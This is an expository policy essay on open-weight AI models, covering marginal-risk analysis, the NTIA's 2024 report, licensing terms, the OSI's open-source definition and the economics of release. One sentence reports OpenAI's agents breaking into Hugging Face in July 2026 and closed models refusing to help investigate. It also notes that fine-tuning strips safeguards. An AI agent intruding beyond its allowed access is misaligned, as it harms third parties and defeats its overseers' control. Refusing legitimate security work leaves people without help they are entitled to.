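The tests would cover cyber risks, biological risks and alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. He welcomed industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He thought testing would have to be global, and that China might cooperate because it has its own reasons to fear biological weapons.

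Amodei agreed with the letter that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition "at least for some use cases". He rejected its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He gave biology as a counterexample, worrying that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, whereas defending against it would take years even in the best case. He compared that defence to Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to produce Covid vaccines.

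The position had changed since 2023, when Seger and colleagues wanted developers to consider withholding weights by default if a model posed a significant threat that its benefits did not outweigh. Bengio and colleagues then set out the risks and benefits but deliberately made no policy recommendations. Amodei later wanted tests of whether open-weight models posed any additional risk, and thought new training methods might make them safer.

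### Four policies that people support

The same premises can lead to quite different policies. The strictest is never to publish the weights of a model above a set capability threshold. The rule is simple, but someone must decide where to put the threshold, and a permanent ban would still apply after defences improved. Seger and colleagues expected some models to become safe to publish later, so they recommended withholding them "at least initially".

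That qualification leads to delayed release, in which a developer keeps the weights private until defenders have had time to prepare. How much this achieves depends on whom it delays. It does not delay a government that trains its own models, and a well-funded criminal group may find another model, but an amateur who relies on free downloads may have to wait. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic analysis of release decisions, distinguishes the release lag from the time an attacker needs to find a substitute and from the time it takes to mount an attack or put a defence in place. A four-month lag therefore does not guarantee four months of safety, and it does little good unless someone uses the time to build defences.

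A developer can also limit access to vetted users. Approved researchers might download the weights or study the model on the developer's own computers. Downloads are riskier because the weights can leak. Meta restricted its first LLaMA model to researchers in 2023, and someone leaked the weights within about a week. Keeping the weights on the developer's computers avoids this, but it lets a private company decide which scientists and businesses may use the best tools, which is much the same power that worries competition regulators.

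The mildest policy is to test every highly capable model before release and decide afterwards. Seger and colleagues argued that testers must be able to fine-tune the model, since attackers will. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes a test like this from August 2025, in which the company trained gpt-oss, its open-weight model, to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity and measured the result. Such tests can give a developer good reason not to publish, but a reassuring result may only mean that the testers missed something. Testing is also compatible with any of the stricter policies, because a developer needs some measure of danger before it can apply a threshold, plan a delay or choose whom to vet.

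### Does the case serve closed developers?

Companies that sell access to closed models gain if their competitors cannot publish weights. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, claiming that the company wanted rules that only it could easily meet, which would shut out start-ups and open-source models (Fortune, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*).

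Amodei answered that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, "but that has never been my goal". His proposals partly support this, since he opposed the ban that would have helped Anthropic most directly and wanted testing that would also apply to Anthropic's own models. Commercial interest also doesn't explain who signed the industry letter. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* notes that Google and OpenAI signed although they too depend on selling closed models. Yet days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had placed OpenAI on Anthropic's side, so a signature may reveal little about what a company believes.

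His answer doesn't settle whether the measures would favour Anthropic, whatever he intended. The same test can affect open and closed developers very differently. If a closed model gives dangerous answers, its developer can add filters, monitor the accounts that use it and release it anyway. Filters don't help the developer of an open-weight model, who may have to retrain it or give up publishing the weights. A crackdown on distillation would also protect Anthropic from losing revenue to cheaper imitators. These effects may be justified if the danger is real, but the same rules would still burden some developers more than others.

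Anthropic's own experience of restrictions further complicates its position. In June 2026 the US government placed export controls on two of its models, and the company switched both off worldwide because it could not practically check every user's nationality. The Next Web reports that Anthropic called the order disproportionate and argued that other models offered the same capability. Anthropic, unlike a developer that has published weights, could switch its models off or back on as the government required, but a developer barred from publishing could still make the same argument about other models.

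Seger and colleagues warned in 2023 that companies might use safety "as an excuse to gain a competitive advantage". They also feared developers would choose friendly assessors, so they wanted governments to build independent oversight. Axios reports that Anthropic has proposed a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration to screen advanced models before release. An independent regulator would make it harder for any company to bias the tests in its own favour. In his statement, however, Amodei does not specify what test result should stop a developer from publishing a model's weights.

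## The NTIA report and the marginal-risk test

The US government had considered that question two years before Amodei's statement. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023, called for a public consultation as part of the Commerce Department's study of widely available weights. The NTIA therefore asked for comments in February 2024, received 332 and held two public events. It released its report on 30 July (Edwards, 2024, *NTIA Report Recommends Active Monitoring of Risks in Open AI Models*), 20 days after the FTC staff published their post.

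The NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) advised the government not to restrict weights yet, but to monitor the risks and keep the power to restrict them later. The agency thought the evidence was too thin to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. According to FedScoop's *Commerce report recommends government monitor open AI foundation model risks*, Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, described this as "embracing openness", although the agency had kept restrictions available.

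The executive order defined "dual-use foundation models" as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (weights) that can do seriously dangerous things or could easily be modified to do them. Its examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control. A model with such abilities counts even if it has safeguards against their use. In practice, the NTIA left out models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

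### The three options

The strictest option was to restrict the weights of some models by banning publication, controlling exports, requiring licences or making developers widen access in stages. The NTIA thought this might keep models trained on biological data away from amateurs and stop rival governments from building on American work. But restrictions would slow safety research, could push investment abroad, and would achieve little if other countries kept publishing. That last objection is stronger now that most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Some commenters also argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts have found for open-source software.

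At the other extreme, the government could accept open weights or promote them, for example with subsidies. This would burden developers least and help small businesses and academics. However, officials would understand the risks less well and have fewer ways to respond to them.

The NTIA preferred monitoring, which would give the government time to hire experts and let it target specific risks instead of open weights in general. Monitoring would also cost public money and impose duties that small companies would find hardest to meet, and it might expose trade secrets. The agency admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively.

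The NTIA opposed a ban partly because it would cut off the evidence that researchers get from published models. But the agency also recognised that evidence of a model's danger might arrive only after its release, when nobody can withdraw it. Its response was to study closed models closely, because open-weight models tend to match them within months or years.

### Kapoor and Bommasani's framework

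The NTIA used the idea of marginal risk to decide which risks should count. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI, credits an earlier policy brief with urging people to compare open models with closed ones and with older technologies. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues turned the idea into a method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, dated 27 February 2024, the day after the NTIA's request for comments appeared in the Federal Register.

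In this test, marginal risk is the extent to which open-weight models increase the danger of deliberate misuse beyond that of closed models or existing technologies, such as web search. For example, if an open-weight model gives accurate information about pandemic viruses that is already on the internet, it adds little risk, however dangerous the information is.

Their framework has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
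2. Describe the risk that already exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence of what open-weight models add, given that risk and those defences.
5. Work out how easily people could defend themselves against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases. One was the use of AI to turn photographs of real people into sexual images without their consent. People had long done this with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had made more than 100,000 such images with older techniques. Existing defences included a charity that coordinates the removal of these images from social media. Open image models made the problem worse because people could fine-tune them on pictures of a particular person and share the result with others, who could run it on a laptop without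 technical skill. Users of an open model can also easily get around safeguards that closed developers can enforce. The researchers judged the marginal risk considerable and thought it would be hard to defend against.

The other case was finding flaws in software automatically. Attackers already had free tools for this, and defenders used similar tools to find and fix the flaws. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully automated the search with open-weight models. Closed models might not have stopped them, because security engineers routinely look for flaws too, and the model's developer cannot easily tell them from attackers. Defenders also have better access to their own systems than attackers do. The researchers concluded that the marginal risk was low.

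The researchers stated that this conclusion rested on three assumptions: that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, that they would invest in using those tools to update their security, and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. The first and third assumptions look less certain after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and closed models refused to help the company investigate. The incident doesn't prove that open weights now add much risk, since the agents ran on OpenAI's own models. But someone should redo the analysis, and the stated assumptions make it easier to see which parts to redo.

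### Six incomplete studies out of seven

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. A study of personalised scam emails barely addressed how well the protections in email services and operating systems would work. One on disinformation showed that models make propaganda cheaper to write, but did not consider the cost of distributing it, which is probably larger. A study of pandemic viruses did not compare what models offered with what people could find online.

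Seger and colleagues wrote the fullest early statement of the misuse case, but their cybersecurity argument was no stronger. Kapoor and colleagues found that it lacked clearly identified attackers, evidence that open-weight models had contributed to any incident, and a comparison of those models with closed ones.

These criticisms are fair, but they show only that the studies had not measured the added risk, not that it was small. Kapoor and colleagues said so. The practical effect of their framework depends on who has to produce the missing evidence. They wanted researchers to reduce the uncertainty before policymakers considered further intervention, so developers could keep publishing in the meantime. Several of the 25 authors, though not most, worked for organisations that publish or distribute open models, including Meta and Hugging Face.

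They also listed the framework's limits. It does not weigh marginal risks against marginal benefits, so it cannot determine whether a developer should publish. It covers only known dangers. It can show that developers and social media companies need to cooperate, but it cannot make them do so.

Evidence for the competition case is also limited. Kapoor and colleagues wrote that the size of the economic benefits was "largely undocumented" and urged competition regulators to measure it. They warned that the promised gains in choice and price may not appear if businesses choose models mainly for quality.

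### The NTIA's three conditions

Most of those who commented on the test supported it, including Microsoft, Meta, the US Chamber of Commerce and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The NTIA's *Background* chapter sets three conditions that a risk or benefit must meet before it counts as marginal:

1. It differs in size between models with widely available weights and closed models.
2. It is greater for dual-use foundation models than for smaller AI models or for technologies other than AI.
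3. It comes from future open-weight models, over and above those already published.

The comparison with closed models excludes dangers that open and closed models share. Kapoor and colleagues showed ChatGPT and Meta's open-weight Llama 2 the same piece of faulty code, and both spotted the flaw, so publishing Llama 2's weights did not create whatever harm could come from that help. The removal of safeguards by fine-tuning does count as a marginal risk. The developer of a closed model that allows fine-tuning can screen the data that customers send, but the NTIA found that such measures do not work reliably once the weights are public.

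The marginal-risk test excludes much real harm because it compares large models with smaller ones and with other technologies. People make sexual images of children, and of adults who have not consented, with models far below 10 billion parameters, so the NTIA used these images as an example of a problem that restricting large models would not solve. A large model would meet the test if it coached a novice through making a weapon, with help that no search engine could give. In 2024 the agency thought that no model, open or closed, helped more with such tasks than the internet did. A year later, as the last section described, three leading developers could no longer rule out that a model might give such help.

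The two versions of marginal risk therefore give different answers about abusive images. Kapoor and colleagues asked what open models of any size added, and judged these images a considerable risk. The NTIA was advising only on large models, so it set aside the best-documented harm from open weights because the models responsible were too small. This makes sense as advice on a particular policy, but it does not show that open weights had done little harm.

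A danger can also fail the test because equally capable weights are already public. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model's practical knowledge of biology. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, while open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. On that measure, gpt-oss added little to what people could already download. The danger from Kimi K3.1 Pro may pass the test. The model solved more than twice as many problems as Kimi K3 on Moonshot's own test of software vulnerabilities, but confirming that it passes would require results for other companies' open-weight models on the same test.

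The NTIA warned against reading this last condition as permission to publish anything that resembles an existing model. The agency wrote that the test does not make it wise to "distribute an unsafe open model as long as other equally unsafe systems already ...". It thought the government should manage the risks of both open and closed models, and it used marginal risk to avoid treating open-weight models more harshly than equally risky alternatives. But it did not say what should happen to a developer who publishes an unsafe model when many others already exist.

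The timing of the measurement is also a problem. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that a comparison made on the day of release does not settle how much harm may follow, because people can keep fine-tuning the model. At its best, a fine-tuned version might score well above the score that passed.

### What the NTIA found about competition

The NTIA was less confident than Khan that open weights would increase competition. It expected them to help mainly in downstream markets, which "may generally become more competitive", and to have little effect on the companies that build the most advanced models. It also warned that open weights might create only "the perception of more competition".

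Like Khan, the NTIA thought open weights would make it easier for start-ups to enter those markets, but it considered such gains more likely where companies could also get training data, computing, skilled staff and research funding. It also noted that a large company might publish a model to establish its own technology and push competitors out.

Open weights could also reduce the risk that many products fail in the same way because they rely on the same model. But the NTIA observed that a very popular open-weight model could become the one that everybody relies on.

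These findings offer some support for the competition case. They are stronger evidence that open weights help companies that build on models than that they check the companies that train the best ones. The agency did not quantify the benefits, which leaves a gap in its plan because officials are required to weigh them against the risks.

### Indicators, thresholds and the policymaking runway

The NTIA wanted the government to keep a list of specific risks, including unlikely ones. Each risk would have one or more indicators, a threshold for each indicator, and a set of possible responses. Some indicators would describe models, such as their ability to act on the world outside the computer, and others would describe society, such as how easily people can buy materials for a weapon. If an indicator reached its threshold, the government would consider acting.

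The agency most wanted "leading indicators" of what open-weight models would soon be able to do. The best one available was the performance of closed models, so the agency recommended that the government encourage audits of the most capable ones and require them where the law allowed. Size was a poor indicator, since Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, did better on several tests than Llama 2 70B, with 70 billion.

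The release lag, which the NTIA called the "policymaking runway", matters because restrictions work best before a capability appears in public weights. Suppose a closed model crosses a threshold on 1 January and open-weight models lag by four months. Officials then have until about 1 May to confirm the result, choose a response and find the legal authority for it. The NTIA's own report took five months from the request for comments and nine from the executive order. At that speed, the government could easily still be studying a dangerous capability when an open-weight model with that capability is released.

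Crossing a threshold would not be enough to justify a restriction. The NTIA said the government should consider intervening when "the marginal risks substantially outweigh the marginal benefit". It did not define "substantially", and elsewhere in the report it wrote "sufficiently" instead. In the hypothetical case in the last section, publishing a model brought $5 billion a year in benefits and $10 billion in expected harm. Someone who only compared the two would keep the weights private. Under the NTIA's rule, officials would first have to decide whether harm of twice the benefit "substantially" outweighs it, so doubtful cases would tend to end in release.

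The NTIA saw restricting weights as one response among several, and thought the most effective place to act would often be further downstream, for example with better filters for scam emails or controls on dangerous materials. If the government did restrict a model, it could stop publication of the weights but still let the public use the model through a host, give the weights only to approved users, or in the extreme case block all access. The agency wanted "significant evidence of risk" before any such step, and thought that how well a restriction worked would depend significantly on whether other countries took a similar approach.

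### The monitoring template

An appendix gives an example of how a decision might work. The risk in the example is that models enable more people to make a weapon. The two indicators are how much training a person needs to make the weapon with a model's help, and how hard the materials are to get. The NTIA combined these indicators in a grid of possible responses. "Models" below means restricting open weights and access to closed models, "materials" means restricting what people can buy, and "fine-tuning" means security controls on the fine-tuning of closed models.

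| Source of materials | Average person | Hobbyist or specialised bachelor's degree | Specialised master's degree | Specialised doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
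| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Do nothing |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | Do nothing | Do nothing |

For example, suppose someone with a master's degree could make the weapon from materials that a specialist supplier sells without legal restrictions. The government would then consider restricting either the models or the materials. If only people with doctorates could make it, the only suggested response would be to restrict the materials.

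The NTIA said the grid was an illustration, not a proposal for thresholds, which it left to specialists. The grid also leaves out much of the agency's own test. Its indicators don't separate open models from closed ones, or a new model from those already public, and it doesn't include benefits. An official using it would know how dangerous models had become in general, but would need more information to decide whether publishing one set of weights would increase the danger.

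### After the executive order

In January 2025, less than six months after the report came out, President Trump revoked the executive order that had given the NTIA the task of writing it. The report was only advice, so it had no rules to repeal, and the agency's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* page was still on its website in June 2026.

The new administration set out its position in the AI Action Plan of July 2025. The text, archived in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), praises open models because start-ups can use them "without being dependent on a closed model provider", which was one of Khan's main arguments. It adds that many businesses and governments have data too sensitive to send to a closed developer, and that academics often need the weights for rigorous experiments. The plan also argues, as quoted by FedScoop, that open models have "geostrategic value" because they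 could become global standards in business and research. Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) called the support unexpected, because some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from knowledge the United States shared.

The plan came closest to promoting openness, one of the NTIA's three options. It left the decision to publish "fundamentally up to the developer", as FedScoop reports, and recommended five steps to encourage open models, including federal investment in research. According to Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source*, the NTIA, which had collected the 2024 comments, would bring people together to promote open models among small and medium-sized businesses.

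This was only a partial reversal, because the NTIA had also recommended subsidies and shared computing for researchers. But the NTIA wanted the government to support openness while preparing to overrule a developer if the danger grew. The federal government returned to testing in 2026 with a new framework. In August 2026, however, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* still found no clear mechanism for moving from concern to restriction, although both American and British officials had recognised restriction as one of the strongest safeguards.

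Casper and colleagues wrote in 2026 that it was still unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones, citing the 2024 paper by Kapoor and colleagues. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* similarly says that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools and closed models. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed the testing of 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 against four practices they had proposed for models whose weights are public. One family met all four, and most met none.

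## What "open" means, and which parts each side cares about

The FTC staff and the NTIA wrote mainly about weights, but a developer can also publish or withhold the training code, training data and documentation, and it sets the licence terms. Anyone who uses what is released also needs computers. Competitors and attackers need different combinations of these parts, so a release can help one group much more than the other.

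"Competitor" can mean an application company such as the dental start-up, a host, or a rival developer that wants to train a better model.

### What each part is good for

Application companies and hosts need the weights above all. A rival developer gains less from them. It can fine-tune or distil the model, but the weights don't show how the original developer chose its data or which training methods failed. An attacker needs little besides the weights to remove the safeguards.

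Training code is the software and settings that turned the data into weights. It could save a rival developer months of trial and error. Application companies and hosts mostly need the much simpler code that runs the finished model. Attackers don't need the original training code because free tools can fine-tune most open-weight models.

The training data is most valuable to rival developers, who could retrain the model without the material that caused its errors, or add text in a neglected language. Billions of ordinary web pages would give an attacker little beyond what the weights already hold. Some data would be dangerous to publish on its own, such as a collection of instructions for growing viruses, but a developer can leave that out.

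Documentation helps businesses choose a model and helps rivals learn from its developer's methods, but it is often incomplete. The European Open Source AI Index, which checks models part by part, found a model card (a summary of the model and its test results) for Meta's Llama 4, but no datasheet describing the training data and no research paper. Attackers can also use test results to choose a model. The software-vulnerability scores that Moonshot published for Kimi K3.1 Pro are useful to both criminals and security companies.

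The hardware needed to run a model varies enormously. Meta's Muse Glimmer has 30 billion weights, which take up about 15 gigabytes if each is compressed to four bits, so it fits on a good consumer graphics card. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 takes up 595 gigabytes. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about new models, expected it to run on a pair of $10,000 desktop computers. Kimi K3 takes up 1.56 terabytes, so holding it in memory would take at least four of those machines.

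An attacker needs enough hardware to run one copy of a model, or a few copies to attack many targets at once. A host needs enough to serve all its customers at the busiest time of day. A model's size therefore holds back hosts more than determined attackers, although hosts can recover the cost from their customers. Size does offer some protection against amateurs, because someone who can't afford the hardware may have to use a host, which can watch for abuse and close accounts much as the developer of a closed model does. But a criminal can also rent servers and run a private copy.

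### Why licences restrain competitors more than attackers

The Apache 2.0 and MIT licences are permissive, which means they let anyone use, change and sell the licensed material for any purpose as long as they keep the copyright and licence notices. A host can serve a model released under either licence without asking or paying its developer. The price argument for open weights assumes roughly this freedom.

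Many well-known open-weight models come with stricter terms. Under Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025), a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the model's release must ask Meta for a licence, which Meta may refuse. Llama 2 had the same limit, which Fortune (2023) described as a "move to lock out rivals". A start-up that grew past 700 million users after the release would keep its rights to that version. The clause therefore lets small companies build on the model but can exclude the few giants best placed to challenge Meta.

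Llama 2's terms (Meta, 2023) went further and prohibited using the model or its outputs to improve other models, which barred rivals from distilling it. Llama 4's terms allow this if developers begin the name of any such model they distribute with "Llama". Meta can also end the licence of anyone who breaks the terms, and they must then delete the model. A company also loses its licence if it sues, claiming that Llama infringes its intellectual property. A law-abiding business can therefore lose the right to use a model it has already downloaded.

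Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 mainly affects companies that host the model. A host needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates have more than $20 million a year in combined revenue, including revenue unrelated to Kimi. The newsletter Interconnected called the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Companies can use the model internally for free, and those that build it into features of their own products don't count as hosts. They must display the name "Kimi K3" only if a product has more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue.

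The restriction on hosts matters because competition among hosts should lower prices. When Moonshot published the weights on 27 July 2026, seven hosts were already selling K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, as Willison noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). One would expect this if the hosts had to share their revenue with Moonshot, but it is weak evidence because first-day prices may be a poor guide to prices six months later.

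Hosts can add their own restrictions. The data company Databricks forbids its customers to use Kimi models or their outputs to build competing products or AI systems. A customer could avoid this rule by downloading the weights directly, but would then need the hardware to run them.

Suppose a hosting company in Warsaw takes in $25 million a year, and a criminal wants to break into hospital networks. The company needs an agreement with Moonshot to sell access to K3. If it sold access without one, Moonshot could easily find it and sue. The criminal can download K3's weights without signing anything, and Moonshot would probably never find out.

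Some licences also aim to prevent criminal misuse by banning a list of harmful uses. These are generally called *responsible AI licences*. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, for example, prohibits spam, fake reviews and impersonation, among other things. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (2025) reports that the Llama and Gemma models and many DeepSeek models carry restrictions of this kind, and that more research is needed on how effective the restrictions are. A ban may give a developer grounds to act against an identifiable business, such as one that sells fake reviews, but it is unlikely to deter someone already willing to risk prison.

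### The Open Source Initiative's definition

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit organisation that has maintained the standard definition of open-source software since the late 1990s, published a definition for AI on 28 October 2024. The Open Source Initiative requires that anyone be free to use a system for any purpose, study how it works, modify it and share it. To make this possible, the developer must provide three things:

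- the weights and other parameters, on terms that the OSI approves;
- the complete source code for training and running the system, under an approved licence;
- enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system".

The information about data must cover everything the developer used, including data it cannot share. The developer must explain where the data came from and how it selected, labelled and filtered the data. It must also list the publicly available data and any data others can get from third parties, including for a fee.

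The freedom to use a system for any purpose rules out Llama's list of prohibited uses. But a permissive licence is not enough, because the Open Source Initiative (OSI) says that "Open Source weights" must come with the code and data information behind them. The OSI's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* lists the models that volunteers checked while testing the definition. Llama 2 and Mixtral did not pass, although the French company Mistral had published Mixtral's weights under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed, but none of them was a frontier model by 2024.

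The definition allows safety measures but does not require them. It might weaken one safeguard, because a developer that removed dangerous biology from its training data would have to publish its filtering code, which could show an attacker what to put back. The help would probably be small, since anyone able to find suitable replacement material already knows a good deal about the subject.

### The dispute over training data

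The definition does not require developers to publish their full datasets, and most of the criticism was about this. The OSI's reasons are mainly legal. A developer may be allowed to train on medical records or copyrighted text but not to pass them on, and what counts as public domain differs between countries. The OSI's *Explaining the concept of Data information* called sharing the original datasets "full of traps". If the definition had required developers to share them, open-source developers could have trained only on open data, while closed developers went on using everything else. The OSI thought a detailed description would often be good enough. A hospital, for example, could use one to assemble a similar dataset from its own patients' records.

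Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, which supports free software projects, objected that the public could not reproduce a system without its training data. In *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"* (2024), he blamed the lack of a training-data requirement on the OSI's view that a definition was pointless if no existing system could meet it. He thought this view had given too much influence to companies that would profit from the label. He also thought the OSI had acted too early, because its definition of open-source software came at least 12 years after such software was in wide use. He wanted the OSI to call the new text "recommendations" for now. But he wasn't sure that publishing all training data was the only acceptable rule, and he expected a good answer to take at least a decade.

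The security expert Bruce Schneier was blunter, writing that "the training data is the source code", so a definition that allowed secret data made no sense (Schneier, 2024, *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*). He suggested calling models that withhold some data "open weights" instead. That would be a poor name for a model whose developer has published all its code and a full description of its data, because it would group the model with Llama.

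The OSI's director, Stefano Maffulli, replied in the comments under Schneier's post that the definition did not allow secret data and that developers had to release all the data they could legally share. The OSI's FAQ supports him, but the definition only requires developers to describe the data and list where others can get it, so critics who read it literally had a point. Maffulli also said that Meta was "vehemently opposing" the definition because it wanted to keep deciding for itself what counted as open source.

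Other critics thought the standard should allow for degrees of openness. Peter Zaitsev, founder of the database company Percona, called the approach "one size fits all" in ITPro's *New definition of open source AI is "flawed", experts say*. The Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for users' freedom to control their software, wanted a stricter standard. FOSS Force quotes the foundation's rule that a machine-learning application is free only if all its training data is free too. In 2026 the foundation also rejected responsible AI licences, according to Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses are Unethical and Nonfree*.

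The definition also has supporters. At least 20 organisations, including Mozilla, Suse and the Eclipse Foundation, had endorsed it by December 2024, according to Cassel's *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition* (2024). In *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024), Open Future valued it mainly for making clear what is not open-source AI.

The critics' strongest competition argument is about training data that other companies cannot get. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* states that Meta trains its models partly on public posts from Instagram and Facebook and on people's conversations with its AI assistant. Even if Meta described this data well enough to meet the OSI's rule, a start-up could not collect the same material. A rule requiring Meta to publish the data might not help either, because Meta could stop using the open-source label.

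Attackers can do much the same things with a model's weights whether or not its training data is public. The open-source label still has legal consequences, since the EU's AI Act exempts some open-source models from part of its requirements. A safety rule that applied only to "open-source AI" in the OSI's sense would not cover Llama and Kimi, although anyone can download them.

The FTC's term, "open-weights models", avoids the dispute over what "open" means. Although the FTC is a competition agency, its term fits the misuse question better than the competition one, because it covers exactly the models that an attacker can copy but leaves out whether a host may serve them or a rival can learn how to build one. Khan's warning about restrictive licences addressed hosting rights, and the NTIA's warning about a false appearance of competition concerned weights that developers published without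 other components or further work.

### Four releases compared

The table compares four releases. OLMo comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, and its entry is based on the OSI's 2024 review. The other three entries date from 2026. Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026) lists the licence as Apache 2.0. Meta distilled Muse Glimmer from a larger Muse model, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). In August the larger Muse Spark was available only through Meta's paid interface, as Raschka noted in *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes*.

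| Release | Weights | Terms | What competitors still lack | What an attacker gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo (Allen Institute for AI) | Public | Any use allowed | Computing to train or serve it | A private copy of a model well behind the frontier |
| Muse Glimmer (Meta, August 2026) | Public | Apache 2.0, any use allowed | The larger model that Meta distilled | A private copy that runs on a home computer |
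| Kimi K3 (Moonshot, July 2026) | Public | Free for internal use and most products; larger hosts need an agreement | Freedom to host it without Moonshot's agreement, the training data, and expensive hardware | A private copy of a very capable model, given expensive hardware |
| Muse Spark (Meta, as of August 2026) | Private | Paid access on Meta's terms | The weights and everything behind them | Access that Meta can monitor and cut off |

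Kimi K3 is the clearest example of the mismatch. An attacker with the hardware to run it gains as much from the release as it would under Apache 2.0, but the hosts whose competition should lower prices need Moonshot's consent to offer the model. Application companies still benefit, since they can run the model themselves or choose among the approved hosts. Moonshot could help them more by loosening the licence, which wouldn't make the model more useful to attackers.

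Muse Glimmer has a better balance of benefit and risk, because its permissive licence lets hosts compete and its small size probably limits what an attacker can do with it. But it puts less pressure on the prices of the best closed models, because customers with difficult work will still need a stronger model. Meta may change this, since Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2 on tap* reports that it also planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2.

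### Publishing the data and methods without the weights

A developer could publish its training data, code and methods while keeping the weights private, roughly the opposite of what Moonshot did. Rival developers would gain the knowledge that is hardest to get from weights alone, but most attackers would gain very little because they would have to train the model before using it.

Suppose the original model cost $100 million, about what the NTIA estimated for GPT-4, and the published methods let a rival skip the failed experiments and train an equivalent for $40 million. Several dozen companies might be able to afford that, but hardly any criminal group could. A hostile government could afford it too, so the approach would do little against the danger that worried Amodei most.

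The approach would also do little for application companies and hosts. Khan wanted to spare start-ups the cost of training a model, and a start-up with $2 million could not afford training at either $40 million or $100 million. Start-ups would benefit only if a rival developer trained the model and sold access more cheaply. Rivals would also waste money repeating much of the same training. The protection against attackers would weaken as training became cheaper. Once any rival published its own weights, attackers could download a model with the same abilities.

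## Why large companies give models away

The competition case depends on companies continuing to publish models that are expensive to train, so it matters why they do it. Several of the largest publishers of weights earn most of their money from other products, and cheap models help them sell those products.

### Making the complement cheap

Joel Spolsky, who ran a small software company, explained the strategy in a 2002 blog essay, *Strategy Letter V*. Two products are complements if people usually buy them together, like cars and petrol. When one gets cheaper, people buy more of the other. A company therefore gains when its product's complements sell at the "commodity price", the lowest price sellers can sustain. Prices fall to that level when many sellers offer indistinguishable goods. "Smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements," Spolsky wrote. The economists Carl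 Shapiro and Hal Varian had already discussed the idea at length in a 1999 book, as *Laws of Tech* points out.

Spolsky's best example is Microsoft, which deliberately did not give IBM an exclusive licence for its operating system. Hundreds of other manufacturers could then sell compatible computers, and competition among them made the machines cheap. Every extra computer needed an operating system, so Microsoft's sales grew. Spolsky explained IBM's later spending on open-source software in the same way. IBM was becoming a consulting company, and customers who paid less for software would have more use for consultants.

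Netscape published the source code of its web browser, which could have helped it sell server software. But Spolsky thought Netscape's managers had more likely gone along with their programmers than planned the release for that purpose.

A hypothetical cloud company rents computers to online shops that use AI assistants to answer customers. Each shop pays the cloud company $1,000 a month, of which $300 is profit, and pays the developer of a closed model another $1,000. At this total price of $2,000 a month, 10,000 shops want an assistant, and the cloud company makes $36 million a year in profit.

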